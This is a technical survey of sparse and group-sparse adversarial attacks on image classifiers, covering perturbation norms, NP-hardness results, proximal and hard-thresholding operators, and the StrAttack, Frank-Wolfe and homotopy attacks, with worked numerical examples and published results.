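# Sparse and group-sparse adversarial attacks on neural networks by non-convex optimisation

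## What a sparse adversarial attack is and why it is hard to compute

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The change usually would not mislead a person. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the colour values of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "lorry". The best-studied attacks shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse adversarial attack instead changes only a few values, often by a lot. A group-sparse attack also confines the changes to a few patches or regions.

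Attacks differ in what the attacker knows and what the attack must achieve. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes when each input value changes slightly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make the model return a particular wrong label.

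People compute such attacks mainly to find out how badly a model can fail. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use white-box access for this reason, and warn that inaccurate attacks make a model look safer than it is. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) tested an ordinary network that correctly labels 93.9% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. When their strongest combination of attacks could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, the network labelled none correctly. Under the same attacks, four networks trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel scored between 5.3% and 6.7%, and the best network that Zhong and Liu trained on sparse attacks scored 61.7%. Training on sparse attacks clearly helps, but a stronger attack might lower the 61.7%.

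Sparse changes to an input also occur outside the laboratory. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on a road sign, and *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) adds examples from language processing and malware detection. Because a sparse attack alters so little of the input, each change tends to be large, and a defender may be able to spot it, as Croce and Hein (2019) pointed out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*.

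### Sizes and counts

The input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is the array of changes that the attacker adds to it. The entries of the altered input x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Below, λ is the weight on a penalty, and α is the step size of an iterative algorithm.

Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways, and a perturbation that is small by one measure can be large by another. The table gives each measure for the perturbation (0.64, −0.36, 0, 0) and for one that spreads the same total over four entries.

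| Measure | How to compute it | (0.64, −0.36, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count (ℓ0) | number of non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 norm | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean size (ℓ2) | square root of the sum of squares | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Peak change (ℓ∞) | largest absolute change | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Half-quasinorm penalty | sum of the square roots of the absolute changes | 1.4 | 2 |
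| ℓ1/2 quasinorm | the square of that sum | 1.96 | 4 |

The spread-out perturbation is smaller in Euclidean size and peak change, but larger by the count and by the measures in the last two rows. The two perturbations have the same ℓ1 norm.

All the rows except the count and the half-quasinorm penalty come from one formula, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with the peak change as the limit for very large p. The formula gives a norm when p is at least 1, but only a quasinorm when p is between 0 and 1, because it then breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have ℓ1/2 quasinorm 1, but their sum (1, 1) has quasinorm 4. As p shrinks towards 0, the sum Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ approaches the count. At p = 0.1 it is 1.86 for the first vector in the table, whose count is 2. The count is not a norm either, although the literature calls it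 one, because doubling every change doesn't double the count.

A count of changes also needs a unit, which can be an element, a pixel or a group. An element is one colour value of one pixel, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its elements changes. A group is any chosen set of elements treated as a whole, such as a square window. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of 4 × 4 pixels by changing all three colour values of the top-left pixel, the red value of its right-hand neighbour, and the red and blue values of the bottom-right pixel. The attacker has changed six elements, or three pixels, or two groups if the groups are the four 2 × 2 squares that tile the picture. Published figures use different units. Cinà and colleagues count elements, while Zhong and Liu count pixels, and a budget of 20 pixels permits up to 60 changed elements.

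A fixed tiling is a crude way to count regions, because a small patch that straddles a grid line counts as two or four regions. Overlapping groups avoid this problem, but they can be counted in different ways. Zhong and Liu define the group count as the fewest groups that together cover every change. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023) instead count touched windows, meaning all the overlapping square windows of a given size that contain at least one changed element. The 4 × 4 picture has nine 2 × 2 windows. The attack above touches three of them, although two would cover it.

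Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use 8 × 8 windows, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 625. One changed pixel well inside the image lies in 64 of them. Changing a second pixel raises the number of affected windows to 72 if it is right beside the first, or 128 if it is far away, so the count is lower for compact changes. It is also lower, for no good reason, for changes at the edge of the image, since a corner pixel lies in only one window. Sadiku and colleagues therefore also report the number of clusters, which are connected groups of adjacent changed pixels. The small example has two.

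### Three ways to pose the problem

An attacker needs an attack loss, L(x + δ), that falls as the attack gets closer to working. In a targeted attack, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target label. In an untargeted attack, it can be the margin, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input.

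The penalty form adds a charge for the size of the perturbation:

minimise L(x + δ) + λ·R(δ)

Here R is the penalty, for instance the count or the ℓ1 norm, and λ sets the relative weight of the loss and the size of the change. Solving the problem gives the best compromise for that weighting, but it doesn't fix the number of changes in advance or guarantee a misclassification, so in practice the attacker tries several weights. Sadiku and colleagues search for a λ at which the attack works. Heshmati and colleagues restart with more weight on the loss whenever the result fails to fool the model.

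The budget form sets a hard limit k:

minimise L(x + δ), with at most k changes

This form tests whether the model's answer stays the same however an attacker changes up to k places. It suits benchmarks, where all models should face the same attacker. Zhong and Liu use it.

The smallest-change form turns the constraint and the objective round:

minimise the count of δ, provided the model misclassifies x + δ

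The aim is to find the smallest number of changes to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Cinà and colleagues start from this problem, but the objective they optimise is a loss plus a smooth approximation of that number.

An exact solution to the smallest-change form would also show whether an attack exists within any budget k. Approximate methods for one form do not always work as well for the other. Zhong and Liu report that some attacks without a strict limit on the number of changed pixels become much weaker when their perturbations are trimmed to a fixed number.

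The success rate is the share of inputs for which an attack produces the wanted misclassification. For smallest-change attacks, it makes sense to report the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds with at most k changes, as a function of k. Benchmarks in the budget form more often use robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. Averages of the other measures can be misleading. For example, Sadiku and colleagues average the number of changed pixels over successful attacks only, so a method that fails on all the difficult images can still get a low average.

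### Why exact answers are out of reach

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When minimising such a function, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall. Finding a sparse attack is a non-convex problem for two reasons.

The network is one reason the attack is hard to compute. Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.3, so the change δ can run from −0.3 to 0.7, and the model makes a mistake once |δ| reaches 0.5. A reasonable attack loss is −|δ|, which a network can compute with two ReLU units (a ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). An attacker who starts just below zero and follows the slope downhill ends at −0.3, where every permitted small step raises the loss and the model is still right. Starting just above zero succeeds. Real networks have thousands of inputs and many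 such dead ends.

The other cause of the difficulty is the count of changed places. The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one place, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), changes two, so the set of one-place perturbations is not convex. The count also jumps when a value leaves zero and is flat almost everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide a search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, called the count "ill-suited for standard gradient descent". They instead computed an attack of small Euclidean size, froze the pixels that contributed least, and repeated this until the attack failed. They note that the remaining set of pixels is minimal but may not be the smallest possible.

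Sparse attacks are also hard to compute because their steps are large. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white in one step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error of the gradient's prediction for one pixel by M·C/2, where C is the number of colour channels and M measures how quickly the gradient changes. If each value could move by only 8/255, a common limit for faint attacks, the same reasoning would give a bound about a thousand times smaller. In the same paper's measurements on nine CIFAR-10 models from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28. On five models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted sizes were nearly useless.

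Trying every possibility is impractical. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, and each choice still leaves open how to change those pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) gives (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ as the number of network runs needed for a full grid search over n inputs, where ε is the grid spacing.

There is probably no fast algorithm for finding the smallest successful attack in general, because the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a very large family of problems for which nobody has one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a proof that fits sparse attacks well. The proof starts from the set-cover problem, in which one is given a collection of sets and must pick the fewest that together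 contain every item.

Suppose a network has one input for each of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and one hidden unit for each of the four items in them. An item's hidden unit returns 1 if at least one set containing that item has its input at 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is max(0, s − 3), where s is the sum of the four hidden units. All inputs start at 0, so the output does too. Switching the inputs for {1, 2} and {2, 3} to 1 activates three hidden units and leaves the output at 0. Switching those for {1, 2} and {3, 4} activates all four and raises the output to 1. To get a positive output, an attacker must therefore switch on a set cover, meaning sets that together contain every item, and the smallest attack is the smallest cover. Using values between 0 and 1 does not make a smaller attack possible, because raising an input never lowers the output, so the attacker can set every changed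 input to 1.

The construction works for any collection of sets, and set cover is hard even to approximate. Weng and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of hidden units. They prove the same for real-valued inputs when the ℓ1 norm measures the size of the perturbation. This norm is convex, so the network alone is enough to make the problem hard.

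The penalty alone can also make the problem hard, even when the loss is a well-behaved convex function such as least squares. In *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2015) add to such a loss a penalty such as the count of non-zero entries or an ℓp penalty with p below 1. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value close to the optimum unless P = NP. For the count, the unavoidable error can be as large as the penalty for √d extra non-zero entries in a problem with d variables.

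These theorems all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for all networks and data, but a particular trained classifier may be much easier to attack. For example, changing 20 pixels was enough to fool the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above on every image. Without a general guarantee, a successful attack with 12 changes shows that 12 are enough but not whether 11 would have been, and a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust.

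### The ℓ1 norm as a convex substitute

A standard way to handle a non-convex set is to replace it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) does this to prove that a model withstands few-pixel attacks. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and an attack can change only one of them, by at most 1. The permitted perturbations form a plus sign centred at the origin. Its convex hull is the diamond |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 1, which is the set of perturbations with ℓ1 norm at most 1.

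The diamond is useful because its corners lie on the axes, where only one value changes. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a textbook example with a single linear condition whose sparsest solutions are (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). The line through them is 2δ₁ + 3δ₂ = 3. Here we assume that the model errs once the perturbation reaches this line, and we ignore the limits on pixel values for now. A diamond growing from the origin first meets the line at its corner (0, 1), where only one value changes. A growing circle, representing Euclidean size, first meets it at about (0.46, 0.69), where both values change.

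The argument assumes that the boundary is straight, but a network's boundary may be curved. Suppose the model reacts only when both pixels brighten together, so that the attacker wants the product δ₁δ₂ to be large. Within the diamond, the product is greatest at (0.5, 0.5), a perturbation that respects the ℓ1 limit but changes both pixels. In high dimensions, a perturbation can change far more elements and still respect the limit. One of the ℓ1 limits in Zhong and Liu's comparisons is 12, and on a CIFAR-10 image an attacker could stay within it while changing all 3,072 elements by about 1/256 each, roughly one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Zhong and Liu cite earlier work in which a suite of ℓ1 attacks did fool models with perturbations that were not sparse.

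The sparsity of an ℓ1-type attack also depends on the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares ℓ1-APGD, a projected-gradient attack, with a method called AFW at p = 1.01, which is almost the same norm. ℓ1-APGD gave sparser perturbations on the paper's first measure, but less sparse ones by the plain count on most models.

### The proximal gradient step

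Many algorithms for the penalty form share one device, which treats the loss and the penalty separately. The loss has a usable gradient. The penalty does not, at least at zero, but it is simple enough that one can often solve a small problem containing it exactly. That small problem defines the proximal operator. For a point v and a weight τ,

prox(v) = the u that minimises ½‖u − v‖² + τ·R(u)

where ‖u − v‖ is the Euclidean distance. The result is the best compromise between staying near v and having a low penalty. A proximal gradient step, which some papers call forward-backward splitting, first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss and then applies the operator with τ = αλ:

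new δ = prox(δ − α∇L(x + δ))

For the ℓ1 norm, the operator can be computed separately for each entry v by finding the u that minimises ½(u − v)² + τ|u|. For positive u, the slope of this expression is u − v + τ, which is zero at u = v − τ. This solution is valid only if v is greater than τ. By symmetry, the minimum is at u = v + τ if v is less than −τ. For v between −τ and τ, the minimum is at u = 0. This rule, called soft thresholding, moves each entry towards zero by τ and sets entries with magnitude below τ to exactly zero.

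With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the threshold τ is 0.1. If the current perturbation is (0.3, 0, 0) and the loss gradient is (−1, −0.4, 2), the gradient step gives (0.5, 0.08, −0.4). Soft thresholding turns this into (0.4, 0, −0.3), setting the middle entry back to zero because 0.08 is below τ. A plain gradient method would keep the 0.08, and after a few steps nearly every element of an image would be slightly changed.

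The example also shows a drawback of the ℓ1 penalty, which shrank the two remaining changes by 0.1 each even though the attack depends on them. The ℓ1 penalty grows with the size of every change, while the count rises by one for each nonzero change, whatever its size. Penalties with p below 1 lie in between, and for p = 1/2 the proximal operator also has a closed formula, which Sadiku and colleagues use. With a non-convex loss or penalty, repeating the step leads at best, under suitable conditions, to a critical point. The first-order conditions for a minimum hold there, but the model may still give the right answer.

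## Grouping pixels with convex penalties: StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack

Earlier methods for attacking a few regions of an image used convex penalties or limits. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StrAttack, which penalises the Euclidean size of the change in each region. An attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm followed in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020), and *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) gives the fullest account of it. The loss in both attacks is still non-convex. Both now serve mainly as baselines. Sadiku and colleagues, for example, reran them to show that a non-convex penalty does better.

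### The StrAttack objective

StrAttack slides a window of r × r pixels across the image with stride S and treats the elements in each window position as one group. The groups overlap when S < r. For a CIFAR-10 image, r = S = 2 gives 256 separate groups of 12 elements, while r = 2 and S = 1 gives 31 × 31 = 961 overlapping groups.

The attack then solves

minimise L(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖² + λ·Σ‖δ_g‖

where δ_g is the part of the perturbation inside group g, ‖·‖ is Euclidean size, and the sum runs over all groups. The entries of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, and the peak change may not exceed a limit ε. For L, Xu and colleagues use a multiple of the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of the target label. The loss stops falling once the target label leads by a chosen amount, usually zero.

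The last term makes the result sparse because the group sizes in it are not squared. A squared size is almost flat near zero, so it barely penalises a tiny change. The plain size adds a penalty of λ per unit from the start, so a group stays at exactly zero unless changing it lowers the loss faster than the penalty grows. If every group held a single element, the term would be the ℓ1 norm. Statisticians call the general version the group lasso and have used it since the 2000s to select groups of variables in regression.

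### Group soft thresholding

The proximal operator of the group term is simple when the groups don't overlap, because each group is then a separate problem. For a group with values v and a threshold τ, one needs the u that minimises ½‖u − v‖² + τ‖u‖. Among all vectors u of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as v is closest to it. So only the length is left to choose, and that is the one-dimensional problem that soft thresholding already solves. The answer is

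prox(v) = max(0, 1 − τ/‖v‖)·v

For example, with a threshold of 1, the group (3, 4) has length 5, so the factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and the result is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and the same direction. Any group of length 1 or less becomes zero. These values are larger than any pixel change, to keep the arithmetic easy.

Group soft thresholding keeps or drops a group as a whole. With a threshold of 1, the group (0.3, 4) becomes about (0.23, 3.00), while ordinary soft thresholding gives (0, 3). Breheny and Huang (2012), in *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models*, note the same property in regression, where all the coefficients in a group are non-zero if the group lasso selects it. In an attack, the penalty therefore limits the number of perturbed regions but does not make the changes within a region sparse.

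### Overlapping windows and ADMM

This formula fails when windows overlap. Suppose three elements have values (3, 4, 3), the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and the threshold is 1. Thresholding the first group and then the second gives (2.40, 2.47, 2.32), while the opposite order gives (2.32, 2.47, 2.40). The problem is symmetric and has only one solution, so the first and third entries of that solution must be equal, and neither result is correct. The middle element contributes to the norms of both groups, so shrinking one group changes the factor by which the other should shrink.

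In *Fast Overlapping Group Lasso*, Liu and Ye (2010) knew of no closed formula for the proximal operator with general overlapping groups, so they computed it with an inner optimisation. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) mentions a closed form for nested groups, where any two groups are either disjoint or one inside the other. It doesn't apply to sliding windows, which overlap only partly. StrAttack's objective is further complicated by a squared-size term and two hard limits in addition to the group term.

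Xu and colleagues get round all this with the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. They give each awkward term its own copy of the perturbation and require all the copies to equal a shared version, z. Each copy also has a multiplier, an array that records how far the copy and z have disagreed so far. A number ρ sets how strongly disagreement counts. One round goes as follows:

1. Subtract each copy's multiplier, divided by ρ, from z, and solve that copy's own problem from there. The copy for the squared size scales the result by ρ/(ρ + 2γ). The copy for the limits clips each entry to the permitted range. The copy for the groups applies group soft thresholding with threshold λ/ρ.
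2. Update z with a gradient step on the loss that also pulls it towards the copies: new z = (ηz + ρ·Σ(copy + multiplier/ρ) − ∇L(x + z)) / (η + 3ρ), where a larger η means a smaller step.
3. Add ρ·(copy − z) to each multiplier.

Suppose ρ = λ = 1 and z holds (3, 4) in some group. The group copy becomes (2.4, 3.2). If z has not moved, the multiplier changes from zero to (−0.6, −0.8). In the next round, the thresholding starts from (3.6, 4.8) and returns (3, 4), which matches z. But the update of z averages in the copy plus the multiplier, which is (2.4, 3.2), so the penalty keeps shrinking the group's norm until the gradient of the loss balances it.

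For overlapping windows, Xu and colleagues create a separate group copy for every window. Each copy has only one group to threshold, so the simple formula works again. A CIFAR-10 image has 625 windows of 8 × 8 pixels, so the group copies alone would hold 1.9 million numbers in memory instead of 3,072. The denominator in step 2 also grows with the number of copies. At the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and an initial η of 5, it would be 632 rather than 8, so each gradient would move z far less.

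A last stage refines the attack by holding the smallest changes (those below the 3% quantile of the non-zero changes) at zero, dropping the group penalty, and optimising the remaining elements again. Xu and colleagues report that this refinement succeeded for 73% of the perturbations.

### How StrAttack performed

The experiments used 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with all nine wrong labels as targets. For ImageNet there were 100 images with nine random targets each. The groups were separate squares of 2 × 2 pixels, or 13 × 13 on ImageNet. The main comparison was with Carlini and Wagner's attack of small Euclidean size. Both attacks succeeded every time when the target was random, with these averages:

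| Images (elements in each) | Attack | Changed elements | Euclidean size | Peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | Carlini-Wagner | 493 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| MNIST (784) | StrAttack | 119 | 2.16 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | Carlini-Wagner | 2,956 | 0.35 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | StrAttack | 487 | 0.35 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet (268,203) | Carlini-Wagner | 263,140 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet (268,203) | StrAttack | 52,328 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

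On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed about a sixth as many elements, with a perturbation of nearly the same Euclidean size. On ImageNet it changed a fifth as many, but the perturbation's Euclidean size was more than 50% larger.

The comparison somewhat favours StrAttack, because the rival attack isn't designed to change few elements. When Xu and colleagues trimmed its perturbations to change as many elements as StrAttack's, only 6.7% still worked. But deleting small changes is a poor way to make a sparse attack. Carlini and Wagner's own sparse attack, described earlier, would have been a better test.

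Overlapping windows gave less sparse results, with 562 changed elements on CIFAR-10 compared with 487 for separate windows. Xu and colleagues attribute this to at least two groups controlling each shared region. Window size may also have contributed, since the overlapping windows were 3 × 3 and the separate ones 2 × 2.

StrAttack also did well against defended models. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, it succeeded on 10% of images with a peak change of at most 0.3 and on 99% with at most 0.4. Two attacks that limit only the peak change had similar success rates but altered more than twice as many pixels (654 and 723, compared with 279 for StrAttack). StrAttack still always succeeded against an MNIST network retrained on 9,000 StrAttack examples, though the average Euclidean size of the attack rose from 2.16 to 2.61.

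### The nuclear norm of a patch

Kazemi and colleagues instead measure each patch with the nuclear norm. One colour channel of a patch is a matrix, and the singular value decomposition expresses it as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, scaled to Euclidean size 1. The weights are the singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum.

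Two patches of 2 × 2 pixels in which every value changes by 0.1, up or down, have the same Euclidean norm, 0.2, but can have different nuclear norms. If all four changes are positive, a single pattern describes the patch, and its nuclear norm is 0.2. If one of the four is negative, the patch needs two patterns with weights of about 0.14 each, and its nuclear norm is 0.28. Penalising the nuclear norm therefore favours changes built from few patterns (a matrix of low rank), much as penalising the ℓ1 norm favours changes with few nonzero values. On images, low-rank changes tend to look like blur.

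Applied to a whole image, the nuclear norm does not give a sparse attack. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* reports changes to nearly all pixels, by 1 to 5 steps out of 255. Kazemi and colleagues therefore divide the image into separate patches and add up the nuclear norms of the patches. This sum, the nuclear group norm, is again convex. The attack is

minimise L(x + δ), provided the nuclear group norm of δ is at most B

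where L is minus the cross-entropy of the true label. This limits the total size of the changes, not their number.

### How Frank-Wolfe stays within the limit

A projected-gradient attack would take a gradient step, leave the permitted set, and then look for the nearest permitted point. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids leaving the set at all. It replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current perturbation and finds the permitted point s where that approximation is lowest. Then it moves part of the way there:

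new δ = (1 − θ)δ + θs, with θ between 0 and 1

The set is convex, so every point between δ and s is also permitted, and there is nothing to project.

In the simplest case, the ℓ1 norm, s puts the whole budget on the element with the steepest gradient. Suppose the budget is 1, the current perturbation is (0.6, 0.4, 0), and increasing the third element lowers the loss fastest. Then s = (0, 0, 1). With θ = 0.25, the new perturbation is (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), and its ℓ1 norm is still 1. For the nuclear group norm, s puts the whole budget into one pattern in one patch. This pattern is formed from the singular vectors for the largest singular value of the loss gradient in that patch, with the sign reversed so that the loss falls.

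*Projection Free Rank-Drop Steps* (2017) explains that the linear step takes little computation because it needs only the leading pattern, while projecting onto a nuclear-norm limit needs a full singular value decomposition. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) states that the computation for the projection grows as mn·min(m, n) for an n × m matrix. This product is about 11 million for a 224 × 224 image but only 512 for an 8 × 8 patch, so avoiding the projection matters much less once the image is split into patches.

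In the published method, the exact linear step should choose the patch whose gradient has the largest singular value, but the printed formula chooses the patch whose singular values have the largest sum. If one patch has singular values 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the formula picks the second, although a step in the first would lower the linear approximation by 50% more. The method also enforces the 0-to-1 range of pixel values only at the end, by clipping. Kazemi and colleagues accept that this gives up a convergence guarantee.

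The perturbation starts at zero and each step adds at most one patch, so k steps change at most k patches. Some of the sparsity therefore comes from stopping early. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps changed 2.8 elements on average, while ten projected-gradient steps changed 2,957. This limit allows a total change of only about a quarter of one element's range, and the attack was weak, lowering accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.1%.

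### How the Frank-Wolfe attack performed

Kazemi and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that classified 90% of them correctly before the attack. With B = 1, the whole-image attack changed nearly all 1,024 pixels and cut accuracy to 32.6%. The patch version with the same budget changed 148 pixels and left accuracy at 74.5%. It needed B = 3 to cut accuracy to 34.6%, changing 225 pixels. With B = 5, it changed 297 pixels and cut accuracy to 17.6%. These pixel counts are averages over successful attacks only.

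Their conclusion that their attack is sparser than its rivals is only partly true. On MNIST, Croce and Hein's coordinate search changed 32 pixels on average, while the patch version changed 55 to 90 but fooled the network more often at the larger budgets. The CIFAR-10 comparison with StrAttack is hard to use. The average peak change listed for StrAttack is about 2, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the two attacks were probably on different scales.

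### Why convex penalties keep many small changes

Suppose ten patches influence the model equally, and the attack needs changes whose lengths add up to 1. It could make a change of length 1 in one patch or a change of length 0.1 in each of the ten. StrAttack's group term, the sum of the group sizes, is 1 either way, but its squared term is 1 for the single patch and 0.1 for the ten. With the weights that Xu and colleagues recommend (λ = 2, γ = 1), the total penalty is 3 for the single patch and 2.1 for the ten, so StrAttack would spread the change. The number of changed groups is 1 for the single patch and 10 for the ten, and the sum of the square roots of the lengths is 1 and 3.2. Minimising either of these non-convex measures would therefore put the change in a single patch.

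The limit in the Frank-Wolfe attack doesn't discourage spreading the perturbation across patches either. Each step also multiplies the older patches by 1 − θ, which shrinks them but removes them only if θ is 1. Korotkova and Katrutsa describe variants with "away steps" that can remove old entries, but in their tests these variants did not lower accuracy any further than the plain algorithm did.

The group penalty adds to the problem by shrinking whole groups, just as the ℓ1 penalty shrinks single elements. If it keeps the perturbation in an important patch smaller than the attack needs, other patches have to make up the difference. Breheny and Huang describe this effect in regression, where the group lasso shrinks the true coefficients too much and tends to include spurious ones to compensate. Their loss is convex, so the result is only an analogy for neural networks. StrAttack's refinement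 stage removes the shrinkage by dropping the group penalty, but only after the penalty has chosen the regions.

Well before these attacks appeared, statisticians had a remedy in the minimax concave penalty, which Breheny and Huang apply to groups. It starts with the same slope as the group lasso but flattens out as a group's length grows, so it is not convex. With a threshold of 1 and a penalty that becomes flat at length 3, the proximal operator still sets groups of length 1 or less to zero but leaves (3, 4) unchanged.

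## Penalising the count itself: the homotopy attack

The minimax concave penalty is flat only for large changes, so it still charges less for a small change than for a medium one. The count charges the same for every change. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, kept the count itself in the objective. Their homotopy attack solves

minimise L(x + δ) + λ·(number of changed elements)

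with a peak change of at most ε and all altered values between 0 and 1. L is the cross-entropy of the target label or, in an untargeted attack, the margin, with negative margins treated as zero.

The cap keeps the few changes from being too obvious. Zhu and colleagues set ε to 0.05, about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Because pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the permitted change depends on the element's original value. For example, an element with the value 0.98 can change by −0.05 to 0.02.

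### Hard thresholding with a cap

The proximal operator for the count is simple, even with a cap. A gradient step on the loss first proposes a change v for each element. The operator then compares two candidates. One is zero, and the other is c, the permitted value closest to v. No other value can win, because all non-zero values pay the same penalty and c is the nearest of them. Zero costs v²/2, and c costs (v − c)²/2 + αλ, where α is the step size. The operator therefore returns c if

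v² − (v − c)² > 2αλ

and zero otherwise. This is a form of hard thresholding. Lu (2012), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for ℓ0 Regularized Convex Cone Programming*, derives it for convex losses, but the comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so it works for networks too.

Suppose α = 1 and the gradient step proposes a change of 0.2 under a cap of 0.05. The left side is 0.2² − 0.15² = 0.0175, so the change is kept only if λ is below 0.00875. Without a cap, c would be 0.2 and the change would be kept for any λ below 0.02. The threshold is lower still when the element has less room to change. If its value were 0.98 and the step proposed brightening it, it could change by only 0.02, and λ would have to be below 0.0038.

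Dividing the left side of the rule by 2α gives an estimate of how much lower the loss is with c than with zero, based on the gradient and an assumed curvature of 1/α. An element stays in the perturbation only if this estimated reduction exceeds λ. Such estimates are poor when a pixel can take any value, but capping each change at 0.05 helps. By the reasoning in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the cap makes the bound on the error for one pixel 400 times smaller.

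Unlike soft thresholding, hard thresholding does not shrink the changes that survive, and it leaves no tiny ones. Lu proves that a surviving change is at least as large as the smaller of the cap and √(2αλ). With α = 1 and λ = 0.005, the square root is 0.1, twice the cap, so every surviving change is at an end of its permitted interval.

### Keeping or dropping whole groups

For the group version, Zhu and colleagues divide the image into separate groups and replace the number of changed elements by the number of changed groups. The comparison is the same, except that the savings of all the elements in a group add up before λ is subtracted once. If v and c now stand for all the proposed and clipped values in a group, the group changes to c when

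‖v‖² − ‖v − c‖² > 2αλ

and becomes zero otherwise.

Suppose a group has proposed changes (0.2, 0.1, 0.02), with a cap of 0.05 and α = 1. The clipped values are (0.05, 0.05, 0.02). The three elements contribute 0.0175, 0.0075 and 0.0004 to the left side, for a total of 0.0254, so the attack keeps the group's changes if λ is below 0.0127. Under the element penalty, it would keep the three changes only if λ were below 0.00875, 0.00375 and 0.0002 respectively. At λ = 0.01, the element version would therefore change nothing, while the group version would change all three elements. It would change even the third, which contributes almost nothing, because the penalty for a group does not depend on how many of its elements change.

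Like group soft thresholding, this rule works only for groups that do not overlap.

### Accelerated steps with a safeguard

Repeating the proximal gradient step with this operator would give a working but slow attack. Zhu and colleagues instead use the non-monotone accelerated proximal gradient method (nmAPG), which Li and Lin presented in *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Programming* (2015). *Efficient Inexact Proximal Gradient Algorithm for Nonconvex Problems* (2016) called it the state of the art for problems where both the loss and the penalty are non-convex.

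To accelerate, the method extrapolates before each step by moving a little further in the direction of its last move. If an element's change has just gone from 0.02 to 0.03 and the momentum factor is 0.5, the next step starts from 0.035. The factor starts at 0 and rises towards 1 over the iterations. On convex problems, extrapolation reduces the error after k iterations from the order of 1/k to the order of 1/k².

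On a non-convex problem, the extrapolated point may have a much higher loss than the current one, and a step from there may end at a worse point than the current one. Li and Lin therefore test the result of each extrapolated step. The method accepts the new point if its objective (loss plus penalty) is below a reference value by a margin that grows with the squared length of the step. Otherwise, it also takes an ordinary proximal gradient step from the current point, called the "monitor", and keeps whichever result has the lower objective. With a small enough step size, the monitor step always lowers the objective unless it leaves the point unchanged.

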